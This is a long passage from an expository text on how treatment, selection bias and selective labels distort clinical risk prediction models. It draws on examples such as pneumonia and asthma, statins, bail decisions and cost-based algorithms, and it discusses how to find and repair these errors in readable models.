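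The researchers excluded anyone already taking a statin at the start. They followed each person until a diagnosis of cardiovascular disease, death, departure from the practice, or the end of the data, so they kept following people who started a statin. They did use prescription dates to exclude cholesterol readings taken after a statin was prescribed. But if a statin prevented a heart attack in the fourth year, the data show only that the person didn't have one.

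QRISK3 therefore predicts risk under the statin prescribing of those years. A person can get a low score because similar people started statins after their risk was assessed, as van Geloven and colleagues warned in both papers. If a doctor then decides against a statin because the score is low, the person goes without the treatment that helped make it low.

That prescribing has since changed. *Factors predicting statin prescribing for primary prevention* reports that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) lowered its threshold for statins from a ten-year risk of 20% to 10% in 2014. Sixteen of the 18 years of data used to build QRISK3 came before the change. For a person at 15%, the score mostly reflects years when the guideline did not recommend a statin, so it should be closer to the untreated risk. A score trained on newer records could be further from it.

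In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021) measured the size of this error in a similar model. They used the records of 1.68 million people in England aged 40 to 85, of whom about 14% started a statin during follow-up. One version of their model left out these statins. In the other, they assumed from trial results that a statin cut the risk by 25% from the day a person started it, and predicted the risk without statins.

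The predictions rose slightly. Among 65-year-olds, the average ten-year risk went from 17.3% to 18.5% for men and from 9.91% to 10.4% for women. The share of men above the 10% treatment threshold went from 55.6% to 57.1%, and the share of women from 33.5% to 34.8%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the correction makes little difference to treatment decisions under current guidelines. They had no information on whether people took their pills, and they think the true changes are probably smaller on average than those they modelled.

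The correction is much smaller than in the invented hospital, where 84% of asthmatics got intensive care, which removed most of their risk. This is because only one person in seven in the English records started a statin, and a statin removes a quarter of the risk.

However, the correction affects some groups much more than the averages suggest. Among the 60-year-old men in one of the study's tables, 451 had a risk below 10% when the model ignored statins, and the correction moved 117 of them across that threshold. It did the same for only 136 of 3,264 women of the same age. These samples are not representative, because the table leaves out people whose follow-up ended early without an event. They still suggest that the objection to QRISK3 is minor for most people and more serious for men of about 60 who score just under the threshold. Xu and colleagues also expect a larger effect in populations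 where more people start statins.

### The case for treating by risk alone

When a model predicts untreated risk correctly, the usual next step is to treat the patients at highest risk, without estimating how much each would gain. This is often reasonable. A patient's gain is the untreated risk multiplied by the relative reduction, the proportion of that risk that treatment removes. If a drug cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, a patient at 20% gains 5 percentage points and a patient at 8% gains 2, so ranking by risk also ranks by benefit. With a treatment threshold of 10%, patients at the threshold gain 2.5 points, or one event prevented for every 40 treated.

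The relative reduction can vary, as long as it is no smaller in patients at higher risk. In the invented hospital, intensive care removes 86% of the risk for severe asthmatics and 67% for mild patients without asthma, so the model with the exact untreated risk led to the fewest deaths when it assigned the 980 places. The argument doesn't apply to models of risk under current care, which rank severe asthmatics below severe patients without asthma.

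Ranking by risk also has a statistical advantage over ranking by benefit, because benefit is estimated as the difference between two predictions, and noise in either one can obscure a small difference. Arno and Demeester (2025), in *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records*, cite earlier comparisons in which treating by risk did about as well as treating by estimated benefit, for instance when samples were small or when benefit rose closely with risk.

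*Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect* uses data from a trial of lifestyle changes to prevent diabetes to compare a model based on risk, a model of treatment effects, and a causal forest, which repeatedly splits patients into groups that respond differently to treatment. On most measures, the effect model's predicted benefits matched the observed ones slightly better than the risk model's did, but the risk model was slightly better at ranking patients by benefit (0.664 against 0.660). No difference in performance was statistically significant, though a test on only 617 patients could easily miss a useful difference in either direction.

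Liu and colleagues also accept that an institution may want, for moral reasons, to help the worst-off first, even if its resources would do more good elsewhere. They ask it to state and defend that choice, and not to assume that the people at highest risk are also the ones it can help most.

### When high-risk patients respond less

Ranking patients by risk puts them in the wrong order if the relative reduction from treatment falls fast enough as risk rises. If treatment removed less than a tenth of the risk for the patient at 20%, that patient would gain less than 2 percentage points, and the patient at 8% would be the better one to treat. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, whose predicted costs are very high but whom a care coordinator can do little to help. Someone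 who has just started insulin may be at lower risk but gain much more from a phone call.

If intensive care in the invented hospital lowered the risk of severe asthmatics only from 35% to 30%, with the other numbers unchanged, they would still have the highest untreated risk but would benefit by 5 percentage points instead of 30. With 600 places, the hospital would prevent 30 deaths if it assigned them by untreated risk, because all of them would go to severe asthmatics. It would prevent 82 if it assigned them by benefit, to the 200 severe patients without asthma and the 400 mild asthmatics.

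Two patients can also have the same risk for different reasons and respond differently to treatment. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (2026), a simulation study, averages the predicted effects at each level of baseline risk because patients with the same risk but different characteristics have different predicted effects.

One clear example comes from outside medicine. An American programme predicted how long unemployed people would claim benefits and sent those with the longest predicted claims to compulsory training and job services. Liu and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Black and colleagues, whose model predicted claim length better than earlier models in other states. Even so, predicted claim length was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

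In Cook County, which includes Chicago, officials used a risk score to recommend which defendants judges should release under supervision before trial. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision prevented missed court dates somewhat better among higher-risk defendants, which must be true for ranking by risk to make sense. But the estimated effect was larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and white Hispanic ones, so a single risk threshold did not select the people whom supervision helped most. The researchers caution that this analysis is not enough to set policy.

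Medical evidence suggests that ranking patients by benefit can work better than ranking them by risk. Arno and Demeester found that their method of ranking by benefit did better on synthetic and partly synthetic records, where researchers set the true benefits themselves. This shows that the choice can matter, but not how often it does. On real records, the methods selected substantially different patients, but no one can tell which selection was better because the records don't include how each patient would have fared under a different treatment decision.

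*The High-benefit Approach* applies a causal forest to data from SPRINT, a large trial in which intensive blood pressure control reduced cardiovascular risk by 25%. The original analysis found no significant differences in effect between demographic groups. A later analysis found that among Black participants the benefit depended on whether they lived alone. Ranking patients by blood pressure would not have revealed this, but a pattern found in one subgroup after a trial has ended may be due to chance.

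Sheth and colleagues compared the two rankings in working clinics. They followed 9,266 adults in Washington State on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Teams of health workers, pharmacists and therapists contacted these patients to help them stay out of hospital. From May to August 2024, all the clinics ranked patients by predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. In September, one group of clinics switched to ranking them by how much the programme was likely to reduce that risk. Relative to the clinics that didn't switch, those that did had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months (95% confidence interval 72 to 113).

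Both groups of clinics ranked only the 30% of patients at highest risk, so this is evidence for using benefit to choose among high-risk patients, but not for dropping risk altogether. The study wasn't randomised. The health system and Waymark, the company that runs the programme, chose together which clinics would switch, based partly on which were ready. Several of the study's authors work for Waymark, which covers its costs from savings on hospital care.

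It is also unclear whether the programme caused the whole reduction of 92.4 visits per 1,000 patient-months. Only 31% of the patients ever had a completed contact with the programme, and among them the reduction was 208.4. Averaged over all the patients, that accounts for about 64 of the 92.4. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the rest could be due to chance, but it could also be due to some other difference between the clinics.

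## When only some patients' outcomes can be used

After choosing which risk to predict, a developer needs past patients whose outcomes show it. Often only some patients qualify, such as those who came to hospital, didn't receive the treatment, or had a test ordered by their doctor. *Selection bias* is the distortion that results when the reasons patients are in the data are related to both treatment and outcome. It can make unrelated things look linked, and can hide or reverse a real link.

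### How selection creates false links

Suppose half of all children are good at schoolwork and half are good at sport, and that neither ability affects the other. A school admits anyone who is good at either. Half of its pupils who are good at schoolwork are also good at sport. All of its pupils who are bad at schoolwork are good at sport, because otherwise they wouldn't have got in. Someone who studied only this school would conclude that academic ability gets in the way of sporting ability.

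Griffith, Morris and colleagues use a similar example to explain *colliders* in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (2020). A collider is a variable that two other variables both affect, as both abilities affect admission here. Studying only people with the same value of the collider can create a link between its two causes.

During the pandemic, people reported their activities and infections through phone apps, and researchers built prediction models from the reports. Van Geloven and colleagues consider what would happen if such a model included exercise. Suppose that people are more likely to use the app if they exercise little, have symptoms, or have had recent contact with an infected person. Users who exercise a lot are then more likely than other users to have joined because of symptoms. The model would therefore predict higher infection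 risks for people who exercise, and anyone who took that as advice would exercise less.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Of 20,000 people, half exercise and half don't, and 5% of each group is infected. Among those who exercise, 10% of the uninfected and 50% of the infected join the app. Among the others, 40% of the uninfected and 60% of the infected join. On the app, 20.8% of the exercisers are infected, but only 7.3% of the others. The difference between the groups depends on how exercise and infection together affect the chance of joining. If infection made everyone four times as likely to join, whether or not they exercised, both groups on the app would have the same infection rate, although it would still be above 5%.

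Griffith and colleagues describe similarly unreliable results from a real app, a British symptom tracker. Users who took ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, were twice as likely to report an infection, even after adjustment for age, sex, body mass index, diabetes and heart disease. In an earlier, smaller batch of the data, the odds ratio was above four. Among users who had been tested for the virus, the drugs looked mildly protective, if anything. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that each analysis covered a differently selected group of people. The app's researchers found that selection alone could explain the link between the drugs and reported infection, but this doesn't prove that it did.

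Testing also limits whose outcomes can be used. In the spring of 2020, 1,410 of the 486,967 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running study of volunteers, had a covid-19 test on record. Griffith and colleagues found that 811 of the 2,556 characteristics they checked, including frailty, medication and air pollution, were associated with having been tested. Among tested people, any of these could look like a risk factor for infection without affecting it. According to *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, early studies made health-care work look protective against severe covid-19, because health workers were tested often, while many of the other people tested were ill enough to be in hospital.

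Hospital databases have the same problem. Some models built only from patients with heart conditions predict lower mortality for obese patients than for others. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest a reason in the 2025 journal version of their paper. Obesity is a major cause of heart conditions, so patients with a heart condition who are not obese are more likely to have another cause, perhaps genetic, that is more dangerous and that gaining weight would not remove.

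Hospital admission may also have been a collider in the Pittsburgh pneumonia data. If either asthma or severe pneumonia was enough to get someone admitted, that would be one reason for the asthmatics to have been less ill than the other patients.

A collider does no harm if the model is only used to forecast outcomes for people selected in the same way. Griffith and colleagues give the example of a model developed in London to predict who will test positive. It should work in north-east England if people there get tested for the same reasons. It will do worse at predicting who is infected in the whole population.

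Researchers often can't measure how strong the selection was because they have no data on the people left out, but they can work out how strong it would have to be to explain a result. Griffith and colleagues did this for a reported protective effect of smoking against covid-19, using a scenario in which smokers were 27% of the population but only 5% of the sample. They assumed smoking had no effect and tried a range of selection patterns. In 40% of these patterns, smoking appeared to at least double or halve the odds of infection.

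### Training only on untreated patients

A developer who wants to estimate untreated risk can remove every treated patient and train on the rest. Each remaining label then records Y0, the outcome without treatment, but only for patients whom doctors chose not to treat.

In the invented hospital, this shortcut estimates the asthmatics' untreated risk at 19.4%, as found earlier (31 deaths among 160 untreated patients), instead of the true 25%, because doctors had sent most of the severe cases to intensive care. For patients without asthma, it estimates 10.1% instead of 12%. The error is about three times as large for the asthmatics (5.6 points against 1.9), mainly because doctors had treated 90% of their severe cases but only half of the severe cases among other patients. If the hospital refused intensive care to anyone whose estimated untreated risk was below 20%, using the shortcut would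 exclude the asthmatics.

Adding severity to the model fixes this, because the invented doctors' choices depended only on asthma, severity and chance. The model then gives the correct 35% for severe asthmatics and 10% for mild ones. If the records include severity but the final model can't use it, using severity to weight the untreated patients raises the 19.4% to 25%. The shortcut therefore works when the model includes every reason doctors had for treating people, or when chance decided who was treated, as in the placebo arm of a trial. Even then it wastes data. The 35% comes from only 60 patients, so chance would typically move it by about 6 points.

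Real records seldom include every reason for treating or not treating a patient. Van Geloven and colleagues write that if the New Zealand researchers had trained their heart model only on people who weren't taking blood pressure pills, it would still have given the woman in their example a misleading risk of about 8%, because those people were healthier. Training only on untreated patients can instead overestimate untreated risk when doctors withhold a treatment from patients they consider too ill to benefit, because the untreated patients are then the sicker group.

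In *Explicit inclusion of treatment in prognostic modelling was recommended* (2016), Groenwold, Moons and colleagues tested the shortcut on simulated patients whose true untreated risk they knew. They made 1,000 datasets of 1,000 patients, with two predictors of the outcome and a treatment that halved its odds. In some datasets they assigned treatment at random, and in others patients at higher risk were more likely to be treated. Each model recommended treatment for anyone whose predicted risk was above 10%. The table gives the rates at which the models wrongly failed to recommend treatment.

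| How the model handled past treatment | Treated by chance, both predictors known | Treated by risk, both predictors known | Treated by risk, one predictor missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 20.8% | 24.9% | 35.1% |
| Dropped treated patients | 6.6% | 12.4% | 50.0% |
| Included it as a predictor | 5.8% | 6.3% | 40.9% |

When treatment was given by risk and both predictors were known, dropping the treated patients led to about twice as many wrongly withheld treatments as keeping them and including treatment in the model. The small number of patients who remained probably explains more of this than their low risk, which is the explanation Groenwold and colleagues give. The model already included both reasons for treatment, so a large enough dataset should have removed the error due to low risk. The standard error for one predictor's weight was 0.225 with the treated patients dropped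 and 0.137 with everyone included.

When one predictor was missing, dropping the treated patients left half of those who needed treatment without it, the worst result of the three methods. Ignoring treatment left the fewest without treatment they needed, but it also led to the most people being treated wrongly.

### Leaving out people who are treated later

Some developers also drop anyone who starts treatment during follow-up, so that everyone left in the data stayed untreated throughout. This causes *immortal time bias*. People who start treatment in the second year must have survived the first, so dropping them removes first-year survivors but no first-year deaths.

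Suppose 1,000 people start out untreated and 100 of them die in the first year, so the one-year untreated risk is 10%. At the start of the second year, 300 of the 900 survivors begin treatment. If a developer deletes those 300, 100 deaths remain among 700 people, and the estimated one-year risk rises to 14.3%. Counting the 300 as treated from the first day would be the opposite mistake, because it would attribute their survival in the first year to the treatment, when that year was "immortal time" in which none of them could have died.

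The three dialysis models that excluded everyone who later got a transplant are open to this bias. It raises the estimate of untreated risk, whereas the missing severe cases in the invented hospital lowered it. If a developer makes both mistakes, the errors may not cancel out.

### Models built only on treated patients

Other models learn only from people who got the treatment. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) is a last-resort treatment in which a machine outside the body does some or all of the work of the heart and lungs. It is expensive, complications are common and many patients die anyway, so doctors want help choosing who should get it. *Prognostic models for mortality risk in patients requiring ECMO* (Pladet, Barten and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 58 models from 46 articles. All 58 learned only from patients who were given ECMO, although 11 of the articles aimed to help doctors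 decide whether to start it.

These models estimate the risk of death with ECMO but not without it. Suppose one patient has a 60% risk of death on ECMO and a 95% risk without it, while another has a 20% risk on ECMO and a 25% risk without it. A model trained on ECMO patients can learn only the 60% and the 20%, so the second patient looks like the better candidate. But ECMO would lower the first patient's risk by 35 percentage points and the second's by only 5.

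This mistake is easy to make because about two-thirds of the models used facts recorded before ECMO began, so a doctor could enter them for a patient who hasn't started it. These predictions are more defensible for patients already on ECMO, for instance to tell the family what to expect. Even for them, the two most widely tested ECMO scores had average AUCs of only 0.66 to 0.70, about the same as general intensive care scores. Pladet and colleagues suggest that a model for choosing who gets ECMO would have to include people who did not end up getting it.

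EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, has the same limitation. Van Geloven and colleagues note that it has been suggested as an aid for deciding whether to operate, although its developers used only patients who had the operation. If surgeons turned people down because of frailty that the model doesn't measure, it will underestimate the risk of surgery for similarly frail patients.

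### Outcomes that exist only because of a decision

Researchers could look up the outcomes of patients who were considered for ECMO but didn't get it. In other settings, someone's decision determines whether an outcome exists at all. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, partly by predicting whether they would return to court. Only released defendants can fail to return, so jailed defendants have no outcome, or label, for a model to learn from. Suppose judges jailed people who seemed risky for reasons missing from the file. The released defendants with similar files were then a safer group, and a model trained on them will underestimate the risk of releasing the people who were jailed.

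The paper proposes a method called *contraction*, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 cases at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants and the strict judge releases 700. The researcher starts with the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 200 whom the model rates as riskiest. If fewer of the remaining 700 miss court than of the strict judge's 700, the model has chosen better than the strict judge. This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved. The method can't assess a rule more lenient than the lenient judge, though, because nobody knows what the 100 people that judge jailed would have done.

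Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied bail cases heard in New York City from 2008 to 2013. They predicted risk with gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The model used only information that judges had at the bail hearing. In one policy simulation, following its predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% without changing the jailing rate, or reduced the jailing rate by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. In the New York data, "crime" mainly means failing to appear in court. The simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed, so part of the gain depends on estimates for people with no recorded outcome.

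Methods like contraction need decision-makers who disagree. If every doctor sends asthmatics with pneumonia to intensive care, comparing strict and lenient doctors won't show how asthmatics do without it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes a method that assumes experts are right where they consistently make the same decision, and adds labels that match. It would add high-risk labels for the asthmatics, which would probably have corrected the Pittsburgh models. But if all the doctors share a mistaken belief, the model will learn that too.

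Medical tests create selective labels too. Emergency doctors test for a blocked heart artery only when they suspect one, so untested patients have no result. If a developer labels all of these patients negative, the model learns that anyone the doctors didn't suspect was healthy. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on tested patients and checked its predictions for untested ones against events that show up without a test, such as death or a later heart attack. Untested patients with high predicted risk went on to have such events, which suggests that doctors had missed some blockages. The researchers also compared shifts that tested more patients with shifts that tested fewer, much as one might compare strict and lenient judges.

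Researchers are still working on how to evaluate models with selective labels. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) welcomes Ben-Michael and colleagues' new statistical methods, which they demonstrated in criminal justice. The core difficulty, he writes, is that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process the system is meant to improve.

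### When treatment prevents the recorded event

A complete and correct record can also give the wrong label for the question a model is meant to answer. Suppose a model warns of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. A patient is heading for shock, but a nurse notices, doctors give antibiotics and fluids, and the shock never happens. The record is labelled "no shock", as it would be for someone who was never in danger. For a model of untreated risk, this label is a false negative. Saria and Soleimani make this point in a set of conference slides, *Machine Learning and Counterfactual Reasoning for "Personalized" Decision-Making in Healthcare*, where they write that interventions "censor the true label" and credit Paxton and colleagues (2013) and Dyagilev and Saria.

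Intensive care prevented 213 deaths in the invented hospital, so at least 213 patients are labeled "survived" even though they would have died without it. These false negatives make up 74% of the asthmatics who would have died without intensive care, but only 23% of the other patients who would have died without it. If the percentage were the same in both groups, the model would underestimate both groups' risk by the same proportion and still rank them correctly.

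Saria and Soleimani describe a simulation by Dyagilev and Saria in which patients with flu get sicker and eventually die unless treated. A high temperature and a high white blood cell count both mean greater danger. The simulated doctors respond more to one sign or the other, and the researchers vary this habit between the training and test data. The learned risk scores were highly sensitive to the doctors' habit. If doctors treat every fever promptly, few feverish patients die, and the model gives temperature too little weight for a hospital where doctors are slower to treat fevers.

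One remedy is to count emergency treatment as an outcome, as the Pittsburgh team did when they added some intensive care admissions to their label. In the invented hospital, counting either death or intensive care would give asthmatics a risk of 87% and other patients a risk of 23%. This puts the groups in the right order, but the model then largely predicts what doctors do. A model can also use signs of treatment to make its predictions, as when a sepsis alert comes after doctors have started antibiotics.

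Dyagilev and Saria instead ask clinicians which of two patients is more severely ill, and train a score to agree with their answers. These answers don't depend on whether treatment worked, but the score will reproduce any mistakes the clinicians share.

### Spending as a label for need

Good care makes death and shock rarer, but more care raises health spending. Suppose intensive care is the main expense in the invented hospital, where 840 of the 1,000 asthmatics and 140 of the 1,000 others received it. A model trained on spending would correctly rate the asthmatics as needier, although the model trained on deaths rates them as safer. Spending reflects need here only because the doctors recognised who needed care and had the beds to provide it.

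People who need care but don't get it look healthy when health is measured by spending. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that predicted patients' future costs, which American health systems used to select patients for extra help. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. The algorithm could therefore predict costs accurately and still direct help away from people who needed it.

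*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, cites the use of cost to estimate need as an example of a derived label. It recommends that the people who document a dataset explain who chose the labels, how the labels were generated, and which ones have a high risk of bias.

Giving the model more information can make this problem worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues, contrary to the common view, that an extra input can harm a model. When the label is a stand-in for what the developer really wants to predict, an input can improve predictions of the label but worsen predictions of the real target. Suppose that people who live far from a clinic are slightly sicker than others but spend less on care because the journey is difficult. Adding distance as an input will help a model predict spending,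 but the model will then rate these people as less in need and become worse at finding people who are ill.

Obermeyer and colleagues reduced the bias by training on the number of active chronic conditions instead of cost alone. That count is closer to need, but a condition is recorded only after someone diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor can still look healthier than they are.

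## Finding and editing treatment effects in a trained model

Someone who takes over a finished model can't change the labels it learned from. If the model is readable, though, they can look for places where treatment has lowered the recorded risk and correct those by hand.

### One curve per feature

The readable model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the pneumonia data in 2015 was a *generalised additive model*, which has a separate curve for each feature. To make a prediction, the program reads the patient's score off each curve and adds the scores to a baseline:

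log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Here *p* is the risk of death, so the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of dying. *β*₀ is the baseline, and *f*₁ is the curve for the first feature, *x*₁. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A patient whose scores are all zero has roughly the average risk, about 10% in these data. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the log odds, and one point raises a 10% risk to 23%.

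Caruana and colleagues built the curves from many small decision trees, so a curve can bend or jump wherever the data do. They retrained the model on 100 random resamples of the patients to see how much each curve varied. They also added terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. One of these terms shows that cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients.

The model had an AUC of 0.857 with the pairs and 0.854 without them, compared with 0.846 for random forests (a black-box method that averages many trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The differences are small, but they suggest that making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy here.

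The asthma curve has only two points, for patients with and without asthma. In *GAM Changer*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) trained a similar model on the same data and got a score of −0.2 for asthma, which lowers the predicted odds of death by about 18%. Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and again suspected that early, aggressive care was the reason. The 1990s team also had readable models but had not recognised either pattern.

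### Two signs of treatment

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) made this kind of reading systematic in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. They reasoned that a patient's underlying risk usually changes smoothly as a blood test gets worse, but doctors often start treatment at a round number, so a sudden jump in recorded risk may mark a treatment threshold. Another sign of treatment is recorded risk that falls where it should biologically rise, because the sickest patients get treated and the moderately sick don't.

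Suppose a patient's untreated risk is 2% times the level of an invented blood marker, and treatment brings the risk to 10% at any level. Treatment then lowers risk for patients above 5 and raises it for those below, so its effect can have either sign. If doctors treat all patients at 8 or above, and only those, recorded risk climbs to 16% just below 8 and drops to 10% at 8. Patients between 5 and 8 go without a treatment that would have helped them.

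If doctors follow the threshold loosely, the jump in recorded risk becomes a hump. For example, if the share of patients treated rises steadily from none at 6 to all at 10, recorded risk is 12% at 6, about 13% between 7 and 8, 12% at 9 and 10% at 10. With a strict threshold at 5, where treatment starts to help, recorded risk would rise to 10% and stay there.

Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight cases of this kind by combining four kinds of benefit (treatment flattens the risk, caps it, lowers the marker itself, or helps everyone equally) with strict or loose use of a threshold. They sorted the resulting artefacts into jumps and changes of direction. The simulations show that treatment can produce these shapes, but they can't establish whether it caused a particular shape in real data.

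There is a statistical test for each sign. To test for a jump, the program replaces one step in the curve with a straight line between the neighbouring points. It then compares how probable the patients' actual outcomes are under the two versions:

*T* = log-likelihood with the step − log-likelihood with the straight line

A large positive *T* is evidence that the jump is real, and repeating the calculation on resampled data gives a confidence interval. Using the same patients for training and testing biases the comparison towards the step, because training fitted the step to those patients.

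To find changes of direction, the program calculates the slope between neighbouring points and keeps only its sign. It then locates the turns using changepoint detection, a method for finding where a sequence changes its behaviour. The researchers count only peaks, because a valley usually marks a healthy range. In the pneumonia data, creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, has a valley around 1 mg/dL, which is healthy, and a peak around 3.5 mg/dL.

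### What the search found

In the pneumonia data, risk rises quickly as blood urea nitrogen, another measure of kidney trouble, goes from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stays level up to 80. This is what we would expect if doctors started a treatment at around 40. The pattern is stronger in men, and Lengerich and colleagues suggest that doctors followed the threshold more closely for them.

Risk rises abruptly when systolic blood pressure falls below 80 mmHg. Lengerich and colleagues take this as a sign of a treatment protocol, but a helpful treatment that began at 80 should make the risk drop there. In the invented example, an upward jump would mean that doctors started treatment too early, as with a threshold of 3, which would raise the risk from 6% to 10%. The rise at 80 mmHg could also be explained by something else about patients with such low pressure, and the pneumonia data include no treatments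 to check this against.

Creatinine above 5 mg/dL is associated with lower mortality, although it indicates advanced kidney failure. After adjustment for the other recorded features, a history of chest pain is associated with more than 30% lower odds of death, asthma with 20% lower odds and chronic lung disease with 18% lower odds.

Lengerich and colleagues then looked at three sets of intensive care records that together span three decades, all from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The oldest covers 24,509 hospital stays and the newest 76,540. Some of the signs faded over time. In the oldest records, risk rose sharply between blood urea nitrogen levels of 20 and 35 mg/dL, but in the newest this feature had only a small effect. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 also smoothed out, though risk still rose at 80.

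The sodium curve kept its odd shape throughout. Risk rises as expected once blood sodium goes above the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, but starts to fall at 150. Patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. In the newest records, which include treatments, patients above 150 were more likely to get water and electrolytes.

The odd pattern for creatinine grew stronger. In the newest records, risk is highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and falls sharply above that. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, rises steeply at 3 and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that more patients with moderately high creatinine might benefit from this therapy.

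This evidence is better than the evidence on asthma because the data include who got the treatment, but it still doesn't establish what causes the fall in risk. The second rise in dialysis fits that fall, but the first comes where risk is highest. Some patients with very high creatinine may also have had kidney failure for years and come to intensive care for a less dangerous reason than patients whose kidneys have just failed. Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing the cause will take prospective studies.

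### Odd curves with other causes

A strange curve can come from the way a hospital keeps its records. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found a sharp drop in mortality at exactly 332 on a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Doctors seldom measure this in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The drop therefore reflects a large group of fairly healthy, untested patients. Similarly, the heart rate curve in the pneumonia data is flat from 40 to 120 because the database entered normal rates as 0, so no patient has a recorded rate in that range.

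Other odd patterns may be due to chance. The pneumonia model predicts a lower risk for patients over 100 than for those slightly younger. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the model has overfitted to very few patients. Weld (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, suggests that doctors may treat people more aggressively once they reach 100. People who live that long may also have genes that help them recover. All three explanations fit the curve, but only Weld's would make the lower risk a treatment effect. Having few patients may also affect the creatinine result. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4, a large language model, was shown the pneumonia model's creatinine curve and flagged the falls in risk after about 5.0 and 10.4 as surprising. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals there were wide.

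The way the curves are fitted also affects what a reader sees. Chang and colleagues trained several additive models on records of American defendants. The models were about equally accurate, but one showed no effect of race on reoffending and another showed a strong one. Models built from smooth curves missed the drop at 332. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) warns that forcing curves to be smooth can hide real jumps, such as one in mortality around retirement age. Tree-based curves are better for this search, but they can also pick up jumps that are only noise.

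### Treatment effects that leave no sign

Treatment can also lower recorded risk without leaving anything unusual in the risk curve. Suppose the share of patients treated in the invented marker example rises steadily from none at 5 to half at 15. Recorded risk then climbs smoothly from 10% to 20%, with no jump or fall. The untreated risk at 15 is 30%, so the curve understates it by a third.

A yes-or-no feature such as asthma has no curve that could show a jump, so someone inspecting the model can judge only by the direction of the effect. Doctors noticed the asthma pattern because asthma appeared to lower risk. In the invented town where half of every group went to intensive care, asthma correctly appeared to raise it. A doctor would probably approve that model, although it puts the asthmatics' risk at 14.4% instead of 25%.

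Large models also have too many terms to read in full. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts hospital readmissions, has more than 4,000. They suggest sorting the terms by importance in models of that size, but a very effective treatment can shrink a dangerous condition's term until it looks unimportant.

A language model can do some of the searching. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 copies of models that predict outcomes after a stroke. They had GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audit each copy three times using only the copy's predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same copy, in which a known risk factor lowered the risk by 0.29 points instead of raising it. This was the smallest reversal they planted, and it is slightly larger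 than the asthma effect of −0.2. The prompt named the kinds of problem to look for. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed their test, mostly because they were real but small steps.

None of the planted flaws was an effect that was in the right direction but too weak. Querying the model could not reveal that kind of error unless the auditor already knew how strong the effect should be.

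### Repairing the asthma error by hand

Caruana and colleagues list several ways to change a suspicious asthma term. In a readable model, developers could set the term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. A neural network has no separate asthma term, so developers could instead drop the asthma feature, retrain without the asthmatic patients, or change every asthmatic's label to "died".

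The table shows the effects of these repairs in the invented hospital, using the model whose only feature is asthma. "Reversing" here means changing the term's sign but keeping its size. In the last column, the 980 intensive care places again go to the patients with the highest predicted risk, with ties settled by lottery.

| Repair | Predicted risk, asthma | Predicted risk, no asthma | Deaths among the 2,000 |
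|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 9.3% | 282 |
| Zero the term or drop the feature | 7.9% | 7.9% | 222 |
| Retrain without asthmatics | 9.3% | 9.3% | 222 |
| Reverse the term | 9.3% | 6.4% | 162 |
| Label all asthmatics as deaths | 100% | 9.3% | 162 |
| Correct untreated risk | 25% | 12% | 162 |

Every repair saves lives in this example. Reversing the term works as well as knowing the correct risks, because the hospital only needs to know which group to treat first. But the size of the predicted risk matters if the hospital uses a 10% cut-off to decide who can go without intensive care. The reversed model puts all the asthmatics below the cut-off and predicts 93 deaths among them, but 250 would die. Dropping the feature also puts them below the cut-off, because it gives everyone a predicted risk of 7.9%, the average for all 2,000 patients under current care. This is less than a third of the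 asthmatics' true risk.

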